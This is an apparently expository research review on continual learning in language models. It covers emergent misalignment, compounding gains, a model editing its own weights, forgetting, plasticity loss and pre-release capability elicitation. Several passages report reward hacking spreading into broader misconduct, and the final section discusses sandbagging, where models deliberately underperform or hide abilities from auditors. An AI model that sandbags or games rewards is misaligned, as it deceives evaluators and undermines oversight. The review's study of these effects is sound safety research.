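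Other training data can make a smaller or much larger share of answers misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that in three models that researchers had deliberately misaligned with narrow medical, financial or sports data, 27 to 35 per cent of answers to prompts outside the training subject were misaligned. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a sceptical position paper, reports on models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless tastes. Judges still marked 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of their coherent answers as misaligned, while other researchers had reported 4.0 per cent after training on openly malicious code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison like Schreiber and Goldstein's secure copies. Models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways, as *Not All Misalignment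 Is Alike* (2026) found in fine-tuned models.

Schreiber and Goldstein think the effect comes mostly from training for too long. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably worse than its secure counterpart. On average, that checkpoint had learned 93 per cent of the coding task, though in two of the seven affected runs it had learned only 75 and 87 per cent. In one DeepSeek run it came at step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

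Stopping early is also harder in a product that keeps training. Each round normally starts from the last checkpoint, so several short rounds on the same narrow signal can add up to one long one. The signal can be harmful without looking malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which training on reward hacking also led to broader misconduct, although the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models. A live pipeline that rewards a hack for several rounds before anyone notices would train the model in much the same way while people are using it.

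## Do gains keep growing as updates accumulate?

Improvement, like damage, can build up over repeated rounds of training. The total gain depends on whether later rounds help as much as earlier ones. In most published runs, the largest gains come in the first two or three rounds, and nobody has yet shown that a model's earlier updates made its later ones more effective. However, these runs are short, so they are weak evidence of how gains would change over longer ones.

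### Three possible curves

Gains could level off, with each round adding less than the last, or stay steady. They could also speed up if a better model is better at improving itself, for instance because it writes better training data. Suppose the first round adds 4 points on a test with no maximum score, and each later round adds 80, 100 or 120 per cent of what the previous one added.

| Total gain after | Levelling off (80%) | Steady (100%) | Speeding up (120%) |
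|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 3 rounds | 9.8 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| 10 rounds | 17.9 | 40.0 | 103.8 |

After two rounds, the slowest and fastest curves differ by only 1.6 points. A test of 500 questions with one answer each has a margin of error of about four points, which is too large to distinguish them. Researchers would need to score the model on the same unseen tasks after every round, for perhaps ten rounds, and repeat the whole run several times. Each round would also need the same amount of data and computing time, because a round with twice the data may produce a larger gain even if the model has become no better at learning.

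Percentage scores add a difficulty, because they have to flatten before 100 and can seem to speed up before they do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate in RL training with an S-shaped curve, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing time spent, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the computing time at which half the total gain has arrived, and B the steepness. If a model starts at 20 per cent, has a ceiling of 60 per cent, and reaches half its total gain after 1,000 hours, with B equal to 1, then successive doublings from 125 to 8,000 hours add 3.6, 5.3, 6.7, 6.7, 5.3 and 3.6 points. Someone who saw only the first three doublings might think that growth was self-reinforcing.

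The formula has a built-in ceiling, so fitting it can estimate where a run will level off but can't show whether the run must level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both an S-shaped curve and one without a ceiling as approximations to RL training. The fitted curves predicted later scores better for some training data and kinds of test than for others.

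### Notes from one round, weights for the next

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, published in March 2026, built a loop that resembles learning in deployment. Their models played two small text games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a grid with holes in it, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target. Each round had four steps:

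1. The model plays, and the game replies in words, for example that a move hit a wall.
2. The model reads the records of its games and writes down likely rules and useful strategies.
3. A frozen copy of the model gets these notes in its prompt. The model itself trains to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the notes.
4. The updated model goes back to the game and collects new records.

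No step needs a reward or an answer key. The table gives the percentage of games won on unseen maps in the first round.

| Model and game | Original | With notes in the prompt | After training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |

A frozen model with good notes could therefore get most of the gain. Training the weights added another 7.3 and 3.2 points and cleared the prompt to make room for the next round's notes. Clearing the prompt matters for accumulation because the gains from adding notes levelled off as it filled up.

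The second round raised the pass rate again for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Dong, Ye and colleagues plot the later pass rates without printing the numbers, so the later gains are hard to compare with the first. By the third round, the smallest model's replies on Frozen Lake had shrunk to about 70 per cent of their original length. Within a round, performance levelled off after about 20 gradient steps. New games played by the improved model seem to have restarted progress, which more training on the old games would not have done.

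### A model that writes its own lessons

Growth could speed up if training improved a model's ability to train itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which for factual material is a list of statements that follow from the passage. An inner loop fine-tunes an adapter on the passage and the statements, then tests it on questions with the passage removed. An outer loop tries several self-edits, keeps the one that helped most, and fine-tunes the model to write more self-edits like it.

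The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, in per cent.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Learning to write better self-edits added 7.3 points on single passages and 2.8 on the larger set. Two rounds of the outer loop were enough to outperform GPT-4.1's statements, and later rounds added less and less. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts, after which it had little left to learn about writing self-edits.

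On ARC puzzles, a self-edit specifies the transformations and training settings for the recipe that Akyürek and colleagues designed. As SEAL learned to write self-edits, the share that led a 1-billion-parameter Llama to the right answer rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the hand-tuned settings could solve, and those settings scored 100 per cent, so SEAL was learning to approach a solution already known to work.

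SEAL also gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages as the researchers updated its weights on one new passage after another, though its accuracy did not collapse. They had included nothing to prevent forgetting. A model that loses old facts as it gains new ones can level off even if it learns each new passage as well as it learned the first.

Gains have also slowed or reversed in other methods that train a model on its own selected output. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions from three rounds to five. Scores under two older methods, including the one in SEAL's outer loop, rose and then fell, possibly because the models overfitted to easy examples. Scores under the paper's own method, which collected more hard examples, kept rising, but by smaller amounts. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to tidy up formal proofs. Its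 results peaked after two or three rounds, and the paper's explanation is that the model had by then absorbed the most common and productive rewrites.

Long runs of self-play, in which a system generates its own problems, can stall for a different reason. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes stalling to the problem generator hacking its reward. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, states that "current self-improvement consistently saturates".

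### Editing weights by hand

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, published in November 2026, took gradient descent out of the process. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems. In each session the model could write Python code to inspect and change the weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or record its internal activity. The software refused any code that computed gradients. One edit available to the model was

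W ← W − α u uᵀ W

which weakens, by a fraction α, whatever the matrix W writes in the direction u. The model looked for useful directions by comparing its activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that ran out of tokens.

In the main experiment, the software tested each finished edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not read, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit. Fan and colleagues scored the submitted edits on 490 other problems, using eight answers per problem and the same random seeds before and after the edit. They had chosen the statistical test in advance. The unedited model scored 57.2 per cent.

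| Session | Edit submitted | Gain over the unedited model, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A setting that controls how fast 7 layers forget, raised sharply | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | One direction altered in the last layer | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3 to 7 | None | None |
| 8 | The same setting as in session 1, raised slightly in 48 layers | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The eight consecutive sessions do not show whether gains accumulate, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The abstract describes accuracy that "only rises", and the version in use did go from 57.2 to 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 per cent. These three results came from separate attempts that happened to arrive in ascending order, and three different numbers in random order have a one in six chance of doing so. If sessions 2 and 8 had been swapped, the model in use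 would have got worse.

The edits mostly helped the model finish its answers. Session 8's edit cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, a drop about as large as the rise in accuracy. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The improvement is real and requires no extra compute per answer, but it suggests that the model already had enough mathematical ability and kept failing to stop. Such edits will help less once nearly all the answers finish.

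None of the smaller models in the same family improved itself. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and nine in ten of its code runs failed. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, tested the edited version 17 times without solving anything, and withdrew its edits at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5 per cent to zero.

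These sessions slightly exaggerate the effect of size. Each smaller model had one session working on its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit under that limit. Its successful sessions capped practice answers at 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests. A second task gives a fairer comparison. Fan and colleagues made a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left every copy unable to solve anything. They then asked each undamaged model to repair its copy. The largest model found the damaged matrix and brought its copy back to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original, while the other three copies stayed at zero.

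The experiment did not have an edited model edit itself again, so it does not show whether such gains compound. The paper leaves that test to future work.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Whether gains have to level off depends partly on what the updates add. If RL only makes a model better at finding answers it already produced occasionally, training can't take it beyond the problems the original model could sometimes solve. If RL adds new ability, each round could enable the model to learn from harder problems in the next.

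Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves one on 30 per cent of attempts and the other on 1 per cent. After RL, the rates are 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent because the model has become more reliable on the easier problem. But it now covers less of the test. Its chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92 to 2.5 per cent, which lowers pass@256 from 96 to 51 per cent.

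*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion strictly, as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. This is nearly impossible to check, since even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. In practice, whether a model meets the definition depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL with a verifier, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts increased. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)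 steadily fell. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They concluded that RL had drawn on solutions the original model could already produce. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's reasoning, widened the range of problems solved.

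One reply was that the RL runs had been too short. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged training broadened the range, mostly on tasks where the original model rarely succeeded. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested models from both sides of the argument, including ProRL, which had prolonged training, and four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. None of nine published models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens showed a statistically significant crossover after correction for multiple tests. Token limits had also distorted the comparison, because the original models wrote longer answers, more of which were cut off.

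Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL, fell behind their original model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, so prolonged training had not protected ProRL from this loss on mathematics. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no such loss.

On average, RL helped with hard problems. The loss came from the 2 to 3 per cent of previously solvable problems on which the trained model had converged on one wrong answer. For example, the original model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After prolonged training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

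Coverage can also grow. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a planning task. Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On mathematics, pass@1024 usually fell. They also sorted solutions by strategy and found that 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses once in twenty attempts has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

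Two other papers from 2026 disagree about whether RL expands a model's ability, and neither is decisive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL "does not expand" ability, because pass@1 rose by 2.1 points in a Qwen model while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would be a single problem. *KARL* (2026) argues that RL does expand ability, because a search agent did better in two attempts after three rounds of RL than the original did in sixteen. Greater reliability alone could produce this result. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts, and one that succeeds 35 per cent of the time has a 58 per cent chance in two. The paper's better evidence is that the agent solved problems it had not solved before.

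The most plausible reading is that RL on a model's own attempts mainly makes existing ability more reliable, and sometimes makes a very rare success common enough to matter. For a user willing to run ten attempts but not ten thousand, that can be as useful as a new ability. This reading may also explain why gains from repeated rounds level off on a fixed set of problems. Outside help seems to be a more dependable way to extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave guidance on problems at the edge of the model's range before RL, and both pass@1 and pass@256 rose.

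### The longest published runs

| Run | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| *Better, Faster* | Five rounds | A preset maximum of five rounds, with gains already shrinking |
| *ImProver 2* | Best results at round two or three | Later rounds plateaued or regressed |
| Online Experiential Learning | Up to three rounds | The experiment ended while scores were still rising |
| SEAL | Two rounds for the main results | Diminishing returns |
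| Self-rewriting | Eight sessions, each only one edit deep | Every session restarted from the original weights |
| TTT-Discover | 50 gradient steps on one problem | A fixed budget |

In the studies covered here, researchers tracked a model's score through at most five rounds in which the model produced new training data each round. Single RL runs are longer when measured in gradient steps. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* scored its models after every 100. At the pace Cursor reports for Composer, five rounds would take about a day. Composer has probably been through far more successive checkpoints than any model in the table, but Cursor has not published scores showing how its performance changed across them.

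## Do forgetting and loss of plasticity limit how far a model can drift?

Catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones, and loss of plasticity, in which it becomes slower or worse at learning anything new, could each keep a long series of updates from moving a model far from the version its developer tested, if strong enough. Both effects are real, but they mainly limit how many things a model can get better at, and do much less to limit how far it can improve at any one of them. Forgetting is also a form of drift, since a model that has lost an ability no longer matches its test results.

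### How new training overwrites old skills

Forgetting happens because tasks share weights. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, and training has found the weights (1, 1). In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged because x₂ is 0. The model now solves B but answers 4 on A. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but the gradient for B doesn't depend on A, so training on B never moves w₂ to −1.

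In a large network, a small step on task B changes the loss on task A by approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

Training on B also improves A if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but makes A worse if they point in opposite directions. One remedy is replay, which mixes some of A's examples into the training on B so that A's gradient also affects the updates. Hou and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which a small share of old data, combined with a suitable learning-rate schedule, kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion parameters.

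To measure forgetting, researchers test every task after every stage of training. In this invented example, a model learns A, then B, then C.

| Training stage completed | Accuracy on A (%) | Accuracy on B (%) | Accuracy on C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 72 | 88 | 28 |
| C | 60 | 76 | 80 |

Forgetting on a task is its best earlier score minus its final score. Forgetting is 90 − 60 = 30 points for A and 88 − 76 = 12 points for B, an average of 21. Just after training on each task, the model scored 90 on A, 88 on B and 80 on C. That decline would suggest a loss of plasticity if the tasks were equally hard, but C may be harder.

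### How a network loses the ability to learn

In many networks, a unit (a neuron-like part of the network) outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training changes the unit's weights so that this sum is negative for every input, the gradient for those weights is also zero, and no later training example can make the unit active again.

Growing weights slow learning more gradually. Many networks rescale their internal signals to a standard size, so the direction of a unit's weight vector matters more than its length. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only about 0.6 degrees.

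Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the problem systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs into a long series of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, with 250 passes through the set, and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so falling accuracy would mean the network was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88 per cent on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden units, and some did worse.

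To separate this effect from forgetting, Dohare and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they taught an 18-layer network 100 classes of image, five at a time, and kept all the earlier classes in the training data. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, an RL algorithm that developers also use on language models. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, and most of its network's units had become dormant.

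Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is:

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| Σ |w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out is its outgoing weights. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaces the least useful unit with a new one about once every 200 updates. The new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network at first, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. These replacements were enough to maintain plasticity over thousands of the two-way tasks and to eliminate the deficit in the 100-class experiment. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases, while some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

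Loss of plasticity is therefore a fault of standard training methods that engineers can at least sometimes fix. Behdin and colleagues similarly attribute both forgetting and loss of plasticity to neural networks rather than to continual learning itself. A safety argument that depends on either effect would weaken as training methods improve.

### Large language models lose plasticity slowly

Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge have since tested small ones, with 5 to 314 million parameters, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, measured how quickly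 its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model kept improving until the seventh. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. Three models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so the loss does not depend on abrupt changes of language.

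The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token stages and P is the number of parameters, excluding the token embedding table. A model twice as large can train on about 77 per cent more tokens before it declines. Extrapolated well beyond the models in the study, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model and after about 9 trillion for a seven-billion-parameter model.

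The cause of the plasticity loss is still unclear. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity after its fifth cycle with no further rise in inactive units. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for many cycles while the model got worse at learning.

An earlier study of larger models is consistent with the extrapolation. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval and about 2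 per cent lower on science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model did not show this effect when pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues attribute the problem to models becoming more fragile with training. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that it did more damage the longer a model had been trained. Heavily trained models can therefore be harder to fine-tune, because each change damages more of their existing abilities. The same update may also disturb more of the abilities that nobody has retested, so this difficulty is no reason to worry less about drift.

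A model can also make large gains despite a measurable loss of plasticity. Springer and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 10 trillion that the formula gives for its size. Its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, still gained 15 points on MATH-500 when Zuo and colleagues trained it with TTRL.

### What reduces forgetting

Researchers have compared several remedies with ordinary fine-tuning. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, taught Llama-2-7B to program, either with an adapter or by changing all its weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, either by RL or from supervised examples. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a 1.3-billion-parameter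 model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. In separate runs, they taught it skills and tested what it had forgotten.

| Method | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Solved 49.8% of programming problems (full fine-tuning: 49.7%) | Scored 63.1% on general tests (full fine-tuning: 44.6%) |
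| On-policy RL | Matched supervised fine-tuning | Almost no loss (supervised fine-tuning: substantial loss) |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Learned at least as much as full fine-tuning | Score on other factual questions fell by 11% (LoRA: 71%; full fine-tuning: 89%) |
| Self-distillation | New facts rose from 0 to 89% (supervised fine-tuning: 80%) | No significant loss after learning a skill (supervised fine-tuning: substantial loss) |

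LoRA's advantage depends on the subject and the length of training. The adapter in the table had made four passes through the programming data. After eight, its score on the old tests had fallen from 63.1 to 55.2 per cent. When Biderman and colleagues trained on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning raised the score on school mathematics problems from 14.5 to 29.3 per cent, while the best adapter reached about 20. Both models kept nearly the same score on the old tests, so the adapter learned less mathematics and had no advantage in forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters usually forget less even when they fit the new data equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a penalty on changes from the original model recovered about four points that plain LoRA had lost.

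RL protects old skills by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour on the new task. Suppose a model gives a correct long answer 60 per cent of the time, a correct short answer 10 per cent, and a wrong answer 30 per cent. RL that rewards both correct forms equally tends to keep their ratio, and ends near 86 per cent long and 14 per cent short. Supervised examples that all use the short form would push the model to 100 per cent short. Both versions are always right. Their distance from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

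D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

is 0.36 for RL and 2.30 for the supervised version, where p is the original distribution and q the new one.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a small network to sort digits into odd and even. The KL divergence (taken in the opposite direction) accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers gave the small network labels as close as possible to its existing behaviour.

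An operator can calculate this divergence from new-task data alone, but it does not show which abilities have declined. The researchers have not tested it on frontier models, and they do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old skills.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes RL's advantage to on-policy data, and finds that refreshing the data at the start of each pass through the training set can be enough to limit forgetting. Training only on answers from the initial model caused severe forgetting. Cursor's use of fresh data probably limits forgetting in Composer similarly.

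Sparse memory fine-tuning limits forgetting by reducing how much new facts share weights with other text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced part of one layer with a million memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To learn a fact, the method updates the 500 slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. Updating every slot the fact uses still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. These models had memory slots from the start of training, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to existing models and also found minimal forgetting.

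In this version of self-distillation, the better-informed copy of the model has a worked example in its prompt. The learner trains on its own attempts, so the data are on-policy even without a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence this way, and it kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, earlier skills declined as soon as training moved to the next skill.

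Supervised fine-tuning can even weaken the skill it is meant to teach. The score of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions fell from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on answers that lacked full reasoning. With self-distillation instead, its score rose to 43.7 per cent.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and does not fully prevent forgetting. It also worked poorly on a 3-billion-parameter model that could not make good use of the examples. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds little difference between the two methods on a single task, which suggests that self-distillation helps mainly by protecting earlier skills.

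### A 397-billion-parameter test

Small models may be a poor guide to forgetting in large ones. Hou and colleagues cite work in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, whereas Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal cite studies in which larger models were more robust. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and journalistic work. The team changed all the weights, and the final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in computing. The team designed each stage to preserve existing abilities and assembled a set of tests to check that it had. The table gives a selection of scores, in per cent.

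| Test | Original model | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial safety testing | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Robustness, a safety test | 66.7 | 60.3 |

Thomson did better than the original model on 20 of the 25 benchmarks, and the table includes all five on which it did worse. Its average rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues write that they almost completely eliminated forgetting, which fairly describes the average. But Thomson did worse on two of the three tests of safety and values, which an operator who watched only the average would have missed.

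Snowdon, another retrained version of the same Qwen model, had a bigger loss. A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London trained it to hold different values. Its overall average rose slightly, to 73.6 per cent, but its robustness score fell to 42.2 and its adversarial score to 78.8.

Both models come from planned retraining on carefully chosen data. They show that a large model can gain a lot while losing little on average, but they don't show what would happen after hundreds of automatic updates.

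### Does forgetting make drift safe?

Forgetting probably limits how many skills a model can improve substantially through updates, but the model can still move far from the version its developer tested if it keeps practising one skill. Suppose each round of training adds 10 points to one skill and removes a tenth of the accumulated gain on every other skill. A model that rotates through ten skills levels off at a gain of about 16 points on a skill just after practising it and about 6 points just before its next turn. A model that practises the same skill every round gains 100 points in ten rounds, because that skill never has time to fade. Loss of plasticity could eventually stop further gains in either case.

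Biderman and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. As full fine-tuning on Python code went from 0.25 to 20 billion tokens, the share of programming problems solved rose from 15.2 to 26.3 per cent, while the average on the old tests fell from 62.5 to 54.5. The narrow skill grew despite the forgetting. Products often train a model on a narrow skill too. Every update to Cursor's Tab model, for example, trains it on code completion. A narrow change can also matter for safety, for example if the model gets better at finding security flaws or becomes more likely to flatter.

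Operators can also avoid these limits. Test-time training that discards its update starts each task with the original weights, so neither effect builds up, and it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else while solving one problem. For lasting updates, an operator can save the usage data and periodically retrain from a clean checkpoint, as Amin and colleagues did with their robots. This removes any damage to plasticity from earlier rounds and lets the model train on old and new data together. However, the saved data would come from older versions of the model, so retraining would lose some of the protection that on-policy data gives.

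Even where forgetting limits a model, it doesn't selectively remove dangerous capabilities. It can weaken refusals while the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer a harmful request. Some apparent forgetting is also recoverable, so a low score after an update doesn't prove the ability is gone. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) warns that preventing forgetting by preserving a model's behaviour can also preserve its biases and unsafe capabilities.

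The limit on breadth may weaken too. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models may be able to learn in their weights with little forgetting sooner than many people assume. Its main example is Hope, a design in which different parts of a network update at different speeds. Researchers applied part of the design to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned from its context window lost much of the first language after learning the second, while the version with three update speeds kept nearly all of it. The essay acknowledges that the method may not scale, and that giving each user separate weights would make it harder to serve many people efficiently at once.

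## How is fine-tuning used before release to find what a model could do?

A low score before release, like one after an update, doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Developers and evaluators therefore sometimes fine-tune a copy of the model, test the copy, and use its score as a better estimate of what the model could do. In experiments where researchers knew the model's true ability, fine-tuning on a few correct examples often recovered most of it. Fine-tuning recovered less when the examples were poor, when RL had no successes to reward, or when researchers had built the model to resist training.

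### Why a plain test can understate ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a capability as present if the model performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. This makes a capability much easier to confirm than to rule out, since the right prompt may be one nobody has tried.

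Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a model's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite work by Perez and colleagues in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also know an answer but fail to give it in the form the test requires. The small Qwen model, for example, apparently ran out of tokens before it could answer easy mathematics questions. Fine-tuning on good answers helps with both problems, because the model learns what the test requires and relies less on the prompt to explain it.

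Refusals also hide ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure its ability. Developers can avoid this by testing a copy they have trained to stop refusing, or a checkpoint from before the safety training.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is harder to deal with. A developer might train a model to hide its abilities from an auditor, or a model might hold back on its own. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Meinke and colleagues in which models held back in controlled settings without any instruction to underperform. Supervised fine-tuning works on the training examples even if the model is sandbagging, because each gradient step makes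 the correct answer more likely, whatever made it unlikely before. It is uncertain whether the change carries over to other questions.

### Password-locked models

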